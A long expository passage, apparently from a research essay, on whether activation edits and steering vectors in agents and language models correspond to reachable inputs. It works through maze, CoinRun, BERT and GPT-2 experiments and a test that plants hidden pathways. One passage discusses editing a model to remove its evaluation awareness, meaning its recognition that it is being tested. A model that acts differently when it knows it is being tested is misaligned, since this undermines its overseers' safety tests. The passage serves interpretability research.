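Even if separate inputs can activate each of two features, a single input may not be able to activate both. Cardoso and colleagues searched for inputs that activate pairs of features and succeeded when, for example, one feature responded to a broad topic and the other to a particular word. A prompt containing "Stark magnet" activated both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets. But if each feature fires only on its own narrow set of words, it may be impossible for an input to activate both at the same token, although an edit can easily do so.

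Saini and colleagues compared how steering and prompts aimed at the same behaviour affect the rest of the model's state. They used a sparse autoencoder to count the active features per token. The unedited model had about 50, and adding a steering vector raised the count to more than 150. They also tested prompts from two methods. Prompts from SAEGA, which builds its target direction out of 20 autoencoder features, kept the count between 50 and 60. Prompts from RESGA, which uses a plain difference of averages, raised the count, but by less than steering did. So a state can be unusual by this measure and still be reachable, since RESGA's prompts are real inputs. The change that SAEGA's prompts made was often at right angles to the steering vector, so the prompts had put the model in a different state from the steered one.

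Both methods reduced the share of sycophantic answers in the language model Llama 3.1 from about 72% to 50%, while steering reduced it to 54.5%. The researchers count 50% as neutral because the model then neither favours nor opposes the user's view. A model that answered at random would also score 50%, so this result needs the same kind of control as the CoinRun tests do.

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, tried to match more than one feature but less than a full state. He computed the activations that small chat models would have if a vector for "answer in German" were added at four layers, at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. He then used token swaps to search for 20 extra tokens that, placed after an English request, would bring the unedited activations at those points as close as possible to the steered ones. With these tokens,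 the four models answered 86.7% to 100% of 30 requests in German. On Gemma-2-2B the rate was 86.7%, close to the 90% that steering itself achieved. A version that matched less of the state, by only aligning the activations with the vector's direction, reached 40.0% or 53.3%, depending on which tokens it read.

The match was far from exact. The distance to the steered activations shrank little after about 100 of the 250 steps. When Akar had a larger model rewrite the extra tokens as readable text halfway through, German answers became more common, though the final distance hardly changed. Akar correctly concludes that inputs can produce the same behaviour as the steering vector. But "Please answer in German" would probably do that too, and the experiment doesn't show that any text produces the steered activations.

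### Searching over levels

A researcher studying a game agent can avoid both static and gibberish by searching over the settings the game uses to generate levels. In CoinRun, these might be the positions of the coin and the agent, and the type and position of each obstacle. For each combination, the game renders a frame, the network runs on it without an edit, and the researcher records the feature's value or the distance from the edited activation. This search needs no gradients. With 600 coin positions and 100 agent positions, there are 60,000 frames, a tiny fraction of the number an agent processes in training.

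Every match in such a search is a picture that the agent could meet in the game, so the search needs no penalty to keep the input natural. If the experimenter tries all 60,000 frames and none comes within ε of the edited state, then no frame with those settings does. Searches over prompts can almost never rule out every candidate in this way. A frame with a different background or an extra obstacle might still match, because the search did not vary those settings.

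Searching over levels is enough when the cues correspond to settings of the game, as the coin's position does, in which case no edit is needed. It is also enough when an edit already exists and some frame closely matches the full edited state. For an agent with memory, the experimenter has to search over sequences of frames. These depend on the agent's moves as well as the level, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

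Searching through a game's settings isn't enough when the edit changes something that no setting controls. Silencing the buzzsaw detector in Hilton and colleagues' agent left other signals of the buzzsaw in place. The game can show, hide or move a buzzsaw, but each change affects all the signals together.

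## Whether an edit that an input can reproduce is just a new environment

Suppose one of these searches finds an input x* that puts the unedited network in the edited state s′, so that f(x*) = s′. Then g(s′) = g(f(x*)), which is the unedited network's output on x*. The experimenter could have seen the same behaviour by running the unedited network on x*. On this argument, a reachable edit is an indirect way of building a new environment, and it reveals nothing about an agent's goal that the environment would not.

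The argument requires only that s′ is the full state and that the match is close enough for g to give the same output. It doesn't matter how the experimenter arrived at the edit. Recording the activations on both x and x* also provides the internal evidence, because the numbers that differ are the ones the edit changed.

However, experimenters often don't have x*, and many edits change only part of a state or only one step of an episode. To see how much this matters, we can start with a case where researchers both made the edits and built the environments.

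### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examines an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 corner, so an agent that headed for the corner would nearly always end up close to the cheese. The researchers then ran the agent, without editing its activations, on about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In each maze, the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. Three distances, such as the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach it.

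The researchers used edits to find where the network represents the cheese. In a layer about halfway through, they examined the 128 channels by eye and picked 11 whose active cells follow the cheese around the maze. They then ran the agent on a second maze and patched the activations of these 11 channels from that run into its run on the first. If these channels encode only the cheese's position, a patch from a maze with the cheese in the same place copies over identical numbers and changes nothing. If the other 117 channels also don't depend on where the cheese is, a patch from a maze with the cheese elsewhere produces exactly the state the network would have if the cheese had been moved there.

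Across 200 mazes, patches from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for patches from mazes with the cheese in the same place. So the channels track the cheese, but they also contain something else about the maze, perhaps its walls. When this other information affected the action, the patched state combined parts of two mazes, and probably no maze produces it.

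A stricter test on 30 mazes gave weaker results. Averaged over all open squares, the action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. Patching 11 other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.5% to 0.6%. By this measure, about 70% of the patch's effect appeared even though the cheese had not moved. The measure is crude because it doesn't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at the squares where the agent has to choose.

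The researchers also tested the edit that sets one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, choosing the cell that matches a target square. The agent sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the maze, took the shortest path to each square and multiplied the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that the agent gives to the n correct moves. They then took the nth root,

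(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

so that long and short paths are comparable. On 13-by-13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. It averaged 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a smaller value of 1.0 in each. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means about a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target, and a score of 0.695 about 2.6%.

Putting real cheese on the target square drew the agent there more strongly than either edit, though the paper shows this only in a heat map and gives no average. The researchers infer, as Hilton and colleagues did for buzzsaws, that the edits left out some of the network's mechanisms, in this case for seeking cheese. Part of the gap may instead arise because setting one cell per channel to a hand-tuned value only roughly imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

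Moving the cheese is the better experiment for predicting where the agent goes when the cheese is in a given place. It is easy to do and leaves no doubt about the agent's situation. The edits showed how much of the cheese's effect on the agent passes through the 11 channels, which moving the cheese could not. But this was possible only because the edited states differed from those with moved cheese. The equivalence argument is correct here that an edit exactly reproducing the effect of moving the cheese would have added nothing.

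### Subtracting the cheese

Another edit in the same paper imitates an environment exactly, at least at first. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" for each maze by running the network twice with the agent on its starting square, once with the cheese and once without it, and subtracting the second state from the first. Write f(1, p) for the state with the cheese present and the agent on square p, f(0, p) for the state without the cheese, and p₀ for the starting square. The vector is

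v = f(1, p₀) − f(0, p₀).

Subtracting v while the agent is on its starting square gives f(1, p₀) − v = f(0, p₀), which is the state for the same maze without the cheese. The experimenter could have produced the same state by deleting the cheese from the picture.

The researchers kept subtracting the same v as the agent moved. On another square p, the result equals f(0, p) only if the cheese adds the same numbers to the state wherever the agent stands. This should hold best while the agent is far from the cheese, because each cell at this layer depends on only part of the picture.

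Over 100 mazes, the subtraction made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese when it reached the decision square. In two mazes that the paper illustrates, the edited agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden, but in a third it did not. The algebra implies that the difference in the third maze arises on squares other than the starting one.

Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. On the starting square, this gives 2f(1, p₀) − f(0, p₀), a state that counts the cheese's contribution twice and that no obvious maze produces. The opposite happened with a second vector, which the appendix defines as the state for a maze altered to open a path to the extreme top right, minus the state for the original maze. Adding it made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to. With both vectors, the direction that worked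 leads at least roughly to the state of a real maze, and the direction that failed leads away from it. Two vectors are little evidence, though, and adding the first may have failed because the agent already responds as strongly as it can to cheese it sees.

### An edit at one step of an episode

For an agent, x* is a single frame, so the equivalence covers a single action. Suppose an edit puts the agent in the state it would have if the cheese were on its left, and it steps left. The game then draws the next frame with the cheese where it really is, and the unedited network responds to that frame. To reproduce a whole episode with the cheese moved, the experimenter would have to edit the network at every step to match the frame that the altered game would show.

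The path scores from the maze study use the edited network at every step and stop at the target. If the episode continued past that point, the edit would no longer be equivalent to a new environment. Real cheese ends the episode when the agent reaches it, but an agent that follows an edit reaches an empty square, where the episode continues and the edit still signals cheese. No maze contains cheese that the agent can reach without ending the episode, so for an agent with memory, this sequence has no preimage, even if every frame in it has one.

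A single edit can influence what happens long afterwards. An edit that changes one step at a fork can send an agent into a corridor, which the unedited network would then continue along. The effect is stronger in language models because each word they write becomes part of their next input. Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there, and then let the model continue unedited. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept most of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' general abilities. In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" after the edit and went on to refuse a request for drug synthesis instructions. Brief steering also affected how models formatted a final answer after long reasoning.

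Zhu and Zhu offer two possible explanations and don't decide between them. The edit may leave a lasting change in the model's internal state, or the words the model has already written may cause it to continue as it does. In the second case, everything after "Sorry" is close to what the unedited model would write if given the same request and an answer that began with "Sorry". The edit was needed only to choose the first word, and the rest follows from an input that anyone can produce.

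### Finding which internal variables carry a change

Edits are most useful when they alter only one of the things that a natural change to the input would alter together. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be "is" because its subject is "the skater", and the clause about the officers has already ended. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) asked whether BERT uses its representation of where the clause ends when it chooses the verb.

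Rewriting the sentence can't answer this, because putting the missing verb inside the clause means changing the words around it, which changes the activations in every layer together. Ravfogel and colleagues instead changed the activation at the missing verb in one layer at a time. They trained linear classifiers to separate words inside such clauses from words outside them, which gave eight directions in activation space. They then flipped the sign of the activation's components along these directions where necessary, so that every classifier placed the verb inside the clause, and multiplied these components by four.

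The edit should make BERT choose "are", to agree with the officers. Before the edit, the average probability of the wrong verb was 8%. Editing layer 7 of 12 raised this by 14 percentage points, the largest increase at any layer. Edits in random directions produced no such pattern in this model, though they had larger effects in smaller versions of BERT. Classifiers could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but only edits to the middle layers had the predicted effect. No collection of sentences would reveal this difference between layers, because no sentence changes layer 7 without changing layer 3.

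The equivalence argument doesn't apply to this experiment, because it is very unlikely that any input produces the edited state. The rest of the network's state still represents a sentence whose clause has ended. Ravfogel and colleagues say that their method only approximates the counterfactual. Like every partial patch, the edit creates a mixed state, which can lead to the wrong conclusion, as it did for the agent with three numbers.

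### Sentences that are hard to write

Editing an activation can also be easier than building x*, though not in a maze, where moving the cheese is just as easy. It is harder to change one thing about a sentence without changing others, and language researchers have disagreed for years about whether to edit the text or the representation.

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) consider a classifier that judges whether a news article is positive or negative. A commentator may use harsher adjectives for politicians of the other party, so adjectives and politicians go together in the data. To find out which of them the classifier responds to, one would like to rewrite each article to be about a different politician and change nothing else. But a different politician brings different topics and adjectives, and the text generators of the time couldn't write such articles reliably. People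 could write them, but this was slow and expensive. Feder and colleagues therefore assume that altering the representation of a text is a good approximation to altering the text.

CausaLM trains a second copy of BERT to forget a concept, rather than editing activations during a run. For example, the training can make it hard for a small classifier to tell whether a hidden word is an adjective. It also trains the copy to keep a control concept that might otherwise be lost, such as the other parts of speech. CausaLM then trains a new sentiment classifier on the altered representations and compares its output with that of the original classifier.

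For adjectives, Feder and colleagues could check the result by deleting every adjective from a set of product and movie reviews. This changed the original classifier's probabilities for the positive and negative classes by a total of 0.397 on average, or about 20 percentage points per class. CausaLM's estimate was 0.385, while simply comparing reviews that have many adjectives with reviews that have few gave 0.01. When they skewed the data so that adjectives went strongly with positive reviews, the true effect rose to 0.634, CausaLM's estimate to 0.603, and the simple comparison only to 0.126.

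Where a check was possible, the altered representation recovered the effect of one cue despite its correlation with others. The effect of topics couldn't be checked because nobody can automatically delete a topic from a review, yet topics are the kind of concept for which one would most want to avoid writing new texts. Protecting a control concept also seems to matter, since in experiments on gender and race, a method that erased the concept without doing so substantially overestimated the effect. The comparison also involves two separately trained classifiers, so the later part of the network, g, differs between them. It measures how much a classifier changes when it has to work without adjectives, which may differ from how the original classifier would treat a text without them.

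Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, object that one often can't be sure an edited representation has changed only in the intended respect. They edit the sentences instead. Their program takes a Spanish sentence such as "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code), makes the programmer female, and uses a grammatical analysis to change every word that has to agree: "La programadora talentosa escribió el código".

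The changed sentence is an ordinary input, so the states it produces are reachable, and any reader of Spanish can check what has changed. A native speaker checked 100 of the program's sentences and found 73 correct. The program also writes implausible sentences, such as one in which a man gives birth to six babies. These are useful because they separate the grammar from a context that usually goes with it, just as putting the coin in the middle of a CoinRun level separates the coin from its usual position.

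Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a noun's gender from the model's representation of the whole sentence. The classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on ordinary text, but only about 60% of the time once the test included the changed sentences. They had apparently used the contexts in which masculine and feminine nouns tend to appear as a proxy for gender.

This approach doesn't work for every noun. "Puente" (bridge) is always masculine in Spanish, so the sentence has no feminine version to compare, and Amini and colleagues leave such nouns out. An experimenter could still push the activation for "puente" in the feminine direction, but would have no real sentence to check the result against. The program also handles only grammatical number and gender, so changing a topic or a writing style would require a different method.

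Amini and colleagues also tested how well an edit can reproduce the effect of changing a sentence. They averaged the difference between the representations of masculine and feminine versions of sentences, added this average to (or subtracted it from) the activation for a hidden word, and compared the model's predictions for that word with its predictions on the real changed sentence. The edit removed between 56% and 86% of the difference in predictions, depending on the kind of word and on whether they had changed gender or number, so it reproduced most but not all of the real input's effect. A vector computed by comparing unchanged sentences about men with unchanged sentences about women did about as well.

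*CausaLM*'s case for not editing the text itself has weakened since 2021. *CEBaB* (2022) compares several explanation methods against texts that people rewrote to change one concept at a time, and a naive baseline that approximates the rewritten text by sampling did best. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses language models to write the texts. The researchers state which concepts influence which others, change one, work out what else should change, and have GPT-4o write a text from the new values. They switch off random sampling so that chance doesn't add other differences. The pairs of texts are only as good as the researchers' assumptions about how the concepts influence each other, but producing them no longer takes much human labour.

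Such pairs of texts also make it possible to check edits. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) notes that an edit is difficult to evaluate without two texts that differ only because of it. The paper reconstructs the random choices behind a given text and reuses them with the edited model to get the text that the edited model would have written.

### Inputs that nobody can find

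The equivalence argument requires that the experimenter could have run x*. But an input can exist without anyone being able to find it, since, as Mishra and colleagues note, there are too many prompts to try them all. For example, testers might edit a chat model during a safety test to remove its evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is being tested. A message that the model receives next month may produce the same internal state, but the testers don't have that message yet. The edit could show them now how the model would respond to it, which is worth knowing even though the message will eventually show the same thing.

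This reply needs evidence that x* exists, which is hard to get without finding x* itself. In the maze, the evidence comes from algebra, because subtracting the cheese vector on the starting square gives the state of a maze without cheese. For a steered language model, the theorems rule out an exact match, so testers have to search for an approximate one. Without one, they have only a pseudo-input, a description of the message they would like to have, and they are guessing when they claim that the edited model behaves as it would on a real message.

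### Inputs that nobody had in mind

A search can also find an x* that isn't the situation the experimenter meant to create. If an edit is meant to remove a coin and the search for an input that reproduces it returns static, the equivalence still holds, but g(s′) describes what the agent does on static, not what it would do if there were no coin.

An edit can correspond to a different input from the one the experimenter intended. Avitan and colleagues used an edit that is supposed to erase gender from the representation, so that a linear classifier can't tell whether the person is a man or a woman. When they applied it to biographies of women and converted the results back into text, human readers took the subject to be a man in 66% of cases, compared with 11% for the originals, and found the gender unclear in only 8%. Some of this may come from the inverter, which has to write about somebody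 and may default to "he". Still, an experimenter who used this edit to learn how a model treats a person of unstated gender may often have been testing how it treats a man.

Recovering x* is therefore useful even when the equivalence argument is correct, because it shows which environment the edit stands for and yields an input that can be added to a training set. Avitan and colleagues added their converted biographies to the training data for a classifier that predicts people's professions. Their strongest edit reduced the gap between the classifier's success rates for men and women from 14.3 to 10.6, while lowering its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing pronouns and other explicit signs of gender from the biographies, which requires no activation edit, reduced the gap to 11.2.

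## How an unreachable state can mislead

When no input produces an edited state, the edit can't be replaced by running a real input, and g(s′) describes how the later layers respond to activations the earlier layers never produce. Prompts almost never produce an edited state exactly, even when the edit is too small to matter, so unreachability alone is no reason to distrust an experiment. An edit misleads when the later layers process it through a mechanism they don't use on real inputs, but the output still looks like what the experimenter expected.

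### How far common edits move activations

Grant and colleagues' proof that patching can move a state outside a disc works at any scale. If natural states fill a ball of radius r, a patched state lies r√2 from the centre in the worst case. But in a space with many dimensions, half the coordinates of a typical point on the ball's surface account for about half its squared length, so combining them with the other half of a second such point gives a state about r from the centre. The proof therefore doesn't show how often patches leave the region.

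Grant and colleagues examined three common methods on Llama models. One adds the difference between two average activations, as steering does. Another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it. The third, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), uses gradient descent to search for directions in activation space such that swapping two runs' components along them changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

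For each method, Grant and colleagues compared a set of edited states with the natural states that the edits were meant to imitate. They measured the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, including the sparse autoencoder, which is only supposed to copy the activation, the edited states were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. They add that conclusions drawn with these methods may still be correct, because a departure from natural states can be harmless.

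### Departures that later layers ignore

If the next operation multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. There are often many independent vectors like this. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately) computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no influence on anything that follows. An edit along one of them can move the activations far from every natural state without changing the output.

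A steering vector can also be altered with little change to its effect on behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this result for perturbations at right angles to the vector, across several models and traits. Many different edited states can therefore lead to nearly the same behaviour, and some of them must be farther from the natural states than others.

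Grant and colleagues also describe a harmless case. Suppose that in CoinRun the coin signal is always stronger when the wall signal is strong, but the later layers use only the coin signal's sign. Patching a weak positive coin signal from another frame into one with a strong wall signal then creates a combination that never occurs in the game, but the agent behaves the same way because the coin signal's sign hasn't changed.

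Whether a departure from reachable states is harmless depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Adding a vector v with Wv = 0 to the activations leaves their product with W unchanged but can change the individual terms that add up to it. This would mislead someone who wanted to know what a single activation contributes.

### Departures that open a hidden pathway

A harmful departure activates a hidden pathway, meaning computation that natural states never activate. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes four numbers, h1 to h4, and feeds them to three units:

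- unit 1 computes 0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5,
- unit 2 computes h2 − 0.5,
- unit 3 computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4.

Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative. The network outputs "A" if the three units' outputs sum to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two kinds of natural state. The steering vector from B to A is the average A state minus the average B state, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

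| State | Numbers | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

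Steering changes both kinds of B state to A, so the edit succeeds every time. For the first kind, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is off in every natural state. For the second kind, it comes from unit 1, which also produces the answer for some natural A states. The same vector can therefore work through a hidden pathway on one input and an ordinary unit on another, and we can't tell which from the success rate.

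A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", whose score increases with unit 3 and with a context number. On natural states, C wins only if the context number exceeds 1.25. After an experimenter steers the first kind of B, C wins if the context number exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would conclude that steering changes B to A and does nothing else.

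### A patch through a dormant direction

These networks are artificial, and researchers disagree about how often hidden pathways distort experiments on real models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, started the dispute with an example of a patch along a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1, patching along v changes the activation h to

h + (p′ − p)v,

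where p is the component of h along v, and p′ is the same component in the run that supplies the patch.

Their toy network turns an input x into the state (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3, which equals x. Only h3 carries the input to the output. They call h1 disconnected because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. They call h2 dormant because it would affect the output but is always 0.

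Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. By the usual standard this is a perfect result, although the patch did not change h3. The difference in h1 between the two inputs determined how far the patch moved the state, and the resulting change in h2 changed the output.

No input produces (3, 2, 1), because h2 is 0 for every input. Patching h3, which carries the signal, gives (1, 0, 5), and no input produces that either, because h1 and h3 are always equal. The mismatch is in h1, which doesn't affect the output. Both patches give the right output from an unreachable state, but only the h3 patch is good evidence about how the network works.

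Makelov and colleagues found a similar patch in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives milk to a person whose name is missing, the model fills in "Mary", which requires keeping track of which name came first. Earlier research had found that the MLP at layer 8 contributes hardly anything to this, and replacing that MLP's whole activation didn't push the model towards the wrong name. But patching the same activation along a direction found by DAS removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name.

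To test whether the MLP direction was genuine, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that has no effect on the rest of the model and patched along what remained. The patch's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They applied the same test to a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along the full direction removed 140.7% of the preference for the correct name, so that the model on average favoured the wrong one. Patching along the remaining part still removed 127.5%. They conclude that the MLP direction mostly worked through a dormant pathway, and they expect such directions in every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature from one to the other.

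### The reply by the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, accept Makelov et al.'s mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction will often have a part that those layers ignore. A test that penalizes this part will therefore reject good explanations.

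Wu and colleagues apply the test to h3 in the toy network. Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the one direction that everyone agrees is genuine. But the output is 1.8 only because the remaining vector has a length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 and h3 passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy worse, but it removes the discrepancy.

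The rescaled test also passes the misleading direction between h1 and h2. The toy network has a single output, so the test is left with the same vector whichever direction it starts from. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2, the MLP's output has 768 numbers, so the test can distinguish between directions.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched the name in about 70% of cases, compared with about 4% for the MLP direction. They also point out that a patch can remove about half of a model's preference for the correct name without changing any answer, for example by lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to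 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already responded to this kind of objection by arguing that several components often share a job, so three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues ran a second experiment on facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair may encode only "give the other run's answer". They argue that any learned direction needs to be tested on examples it was not trained on.

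The two groups agree on where GPT-2 keeps the information about name order, and their views later became closer. Atticus Geiger, the second author of the reply, joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues as an author of the conference version of the original paper (2024). In its abstract, they attribute the problem to "naïve approaches" to patching along directions, but still argue that dormant pathways should be common in practice. Neither group could check this directly, because nobody knows which successful patches in an ordinary model work for the wrong reason.

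### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding their own hidden pathways to real models. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran 1,405,500 edits across 928 configurations. The two tasks were to continue a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet".

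Each planted unit reads the activations at a later layer along some direction u and computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b).

Here x is the input to that layer's MLP, and b is slightly larger than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt, so the unit is off on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. If an edit pushes u·x above b, the unit turns on and shifts the model's preference between the two answers. For half of the units, u is a direction in which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit can turn the unit on by overshooting. For the rest, natural activations hardly vary along u.

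Liu and Chen could then run each edit twice, once with the planted units and once without them. They counted an edit as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer with the planted units but not without them.

Liu and Chen made four kinds of pathway. One consists of new units that write directly to the output. Two others send extra signal into existing neurons, either one neuron or 64. The fourth sends the signal into 128 existing neurons, and Liu and Chen clipped each neuron's value to its range on the test prompts. In this "in-range" case, only the combination of values is unnatural.

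Liu and Chen then asked whether any measure could pick out the edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism from among all successful edits. The simplest measures use only the distance between the edited activations and natural ones. Liu and Chen's alternative, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, uses later layers. To compute it, they record the range of each later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer as the edit, then repeat the edited run with each of these neurons held within its range. The score is the resulting drop in the model's preference for that answer, divided by the typical preference on ordinary prompts. For example, if the typical preference is 4 and holding the neurons in range reduces the edited model's preference for "she" from 3 to 0.5, the score is 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

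The table shows how well each measure did across the four models and two tasks. Each number is the probability that the measure scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Pathways that push neurons out of range | In-range pathways |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
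| Mahalanobis distance (adjusted for how much natural states vary in each direction) | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Adding the edit's unnatural part to natural states (Grant and colleagues) | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Holding later neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations towards nearby natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Among successful edits, distance from the nearest natural state was often worse than guessing at identifying those that worked through the wrong mechanism, because they were closer to natural states than the genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the answer, while altering it through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger change. Distance did better when they included failed edits, with most scores between 0.65 and 0.84. It can give a rough idea of which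 edits rely on a planted pathway, but it fails for successful edits, which are the ones researchers base their conclusions on.

The good scores for holding neurons in range need qualification. If new units are otherwise always off, holding them in range switches them off, which is almost the same operation Liu and Chen used to define a wrong-mechanism success. They call this case a sanity check. The scores also vary between runs. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one measure's score changed by 0.21.

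### The case that nothing detects reliably

In-range pathways are harder to detect because holding each neuron within its range has no effect if the neuron never left that range. The method scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before applying the method raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's is/are task. On the he/she task, it still scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. Liu and Chen regard the problem as open.

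Edits that separate correlated cues tend to have this form. In the agent with three numbers, patching the coin signal to 0 gives (0, 1, 1). Each number occurs in training, and only the combination is new. Checking the numbers one at a time would reveal no problem, although the state makes the agent go the wrong way.

### Searches that find the planted pathway

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models with planted pathways. On the he/she task, between 81% and 100% of the successful edits relied mainly on the planted units when these pushed neurons out of range. In GPT-2, the edits succeeded about 90% of the time, and at least 90% of those successes depended on units that no test prompt activates. A high success rate was therefore not evidence of the model's own mechanism. On the is/are task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted units was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47%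 and 76% in Qwen.

They then prevented DAS from using the directions in which the activations vary most, and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. Most of the genuine signal should lie in these directions. DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples in the he/she task, depending on the model, and most of those successes came through planted units. This supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that an optimized direction may rely on a pathway that the model never uses, but it doesn't show how often such pathways occur naturally.

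Liu and Chen scored edits to the unmodified models and counted a success as suspicious if holding later neurons in range removed more than the typical preference on ordinary prompts. For full patches, steering and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples when barred from the direction it had originally found and the single most variable direction, and none of these 2,232 successes was suspicious. This result fits Wu and colleagues' view, since the genuine signal may extend over more directions than the experimenter excluded.

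Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When Liu and Chen restricted DAS in the same way on this model, 49 of 154 successes (about 32%) on the is/are task were suspicious, as were 47 of 155 when they excluded four directions. On the he/she task, the corresponding counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from edits to the last token at one layer, and they involved normally active neurons that were outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without planted units, they can't confirm that the mechanism is wrong. Later layers may also compensate when neurons are held in range, which can make the model seem to depend on those neurons more than it does.

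The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. On planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of the successes that used the wrong mechanism when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when neurons stayed within it. So ordinary edits to these models on these tasks seem not to rely on neurons outside their range, but they could rely on unusual combinations of values within it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss a pathway through attention.

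### Flagging edits by distance

Some software nevertheless uses distance as a warning. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of its tools fits a Gaussian distribution to a component's natural activations and flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance from that distribution is greater than 2. It labels a flagged edit harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the two answers' scores, and pernicious otherwise.

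The threshold of 2 seems far too low for activations with this many dimensions. For a Gaussian with d independent dimensions, the typical Mahalanobis distance of a natural point is about √d. The reward models that Nadaf studies have 4,096 activations per position, so the typical distance would be about 64. Unless the library rescales the distance, the threshold would flag practically every activation, including those from unedited runs.

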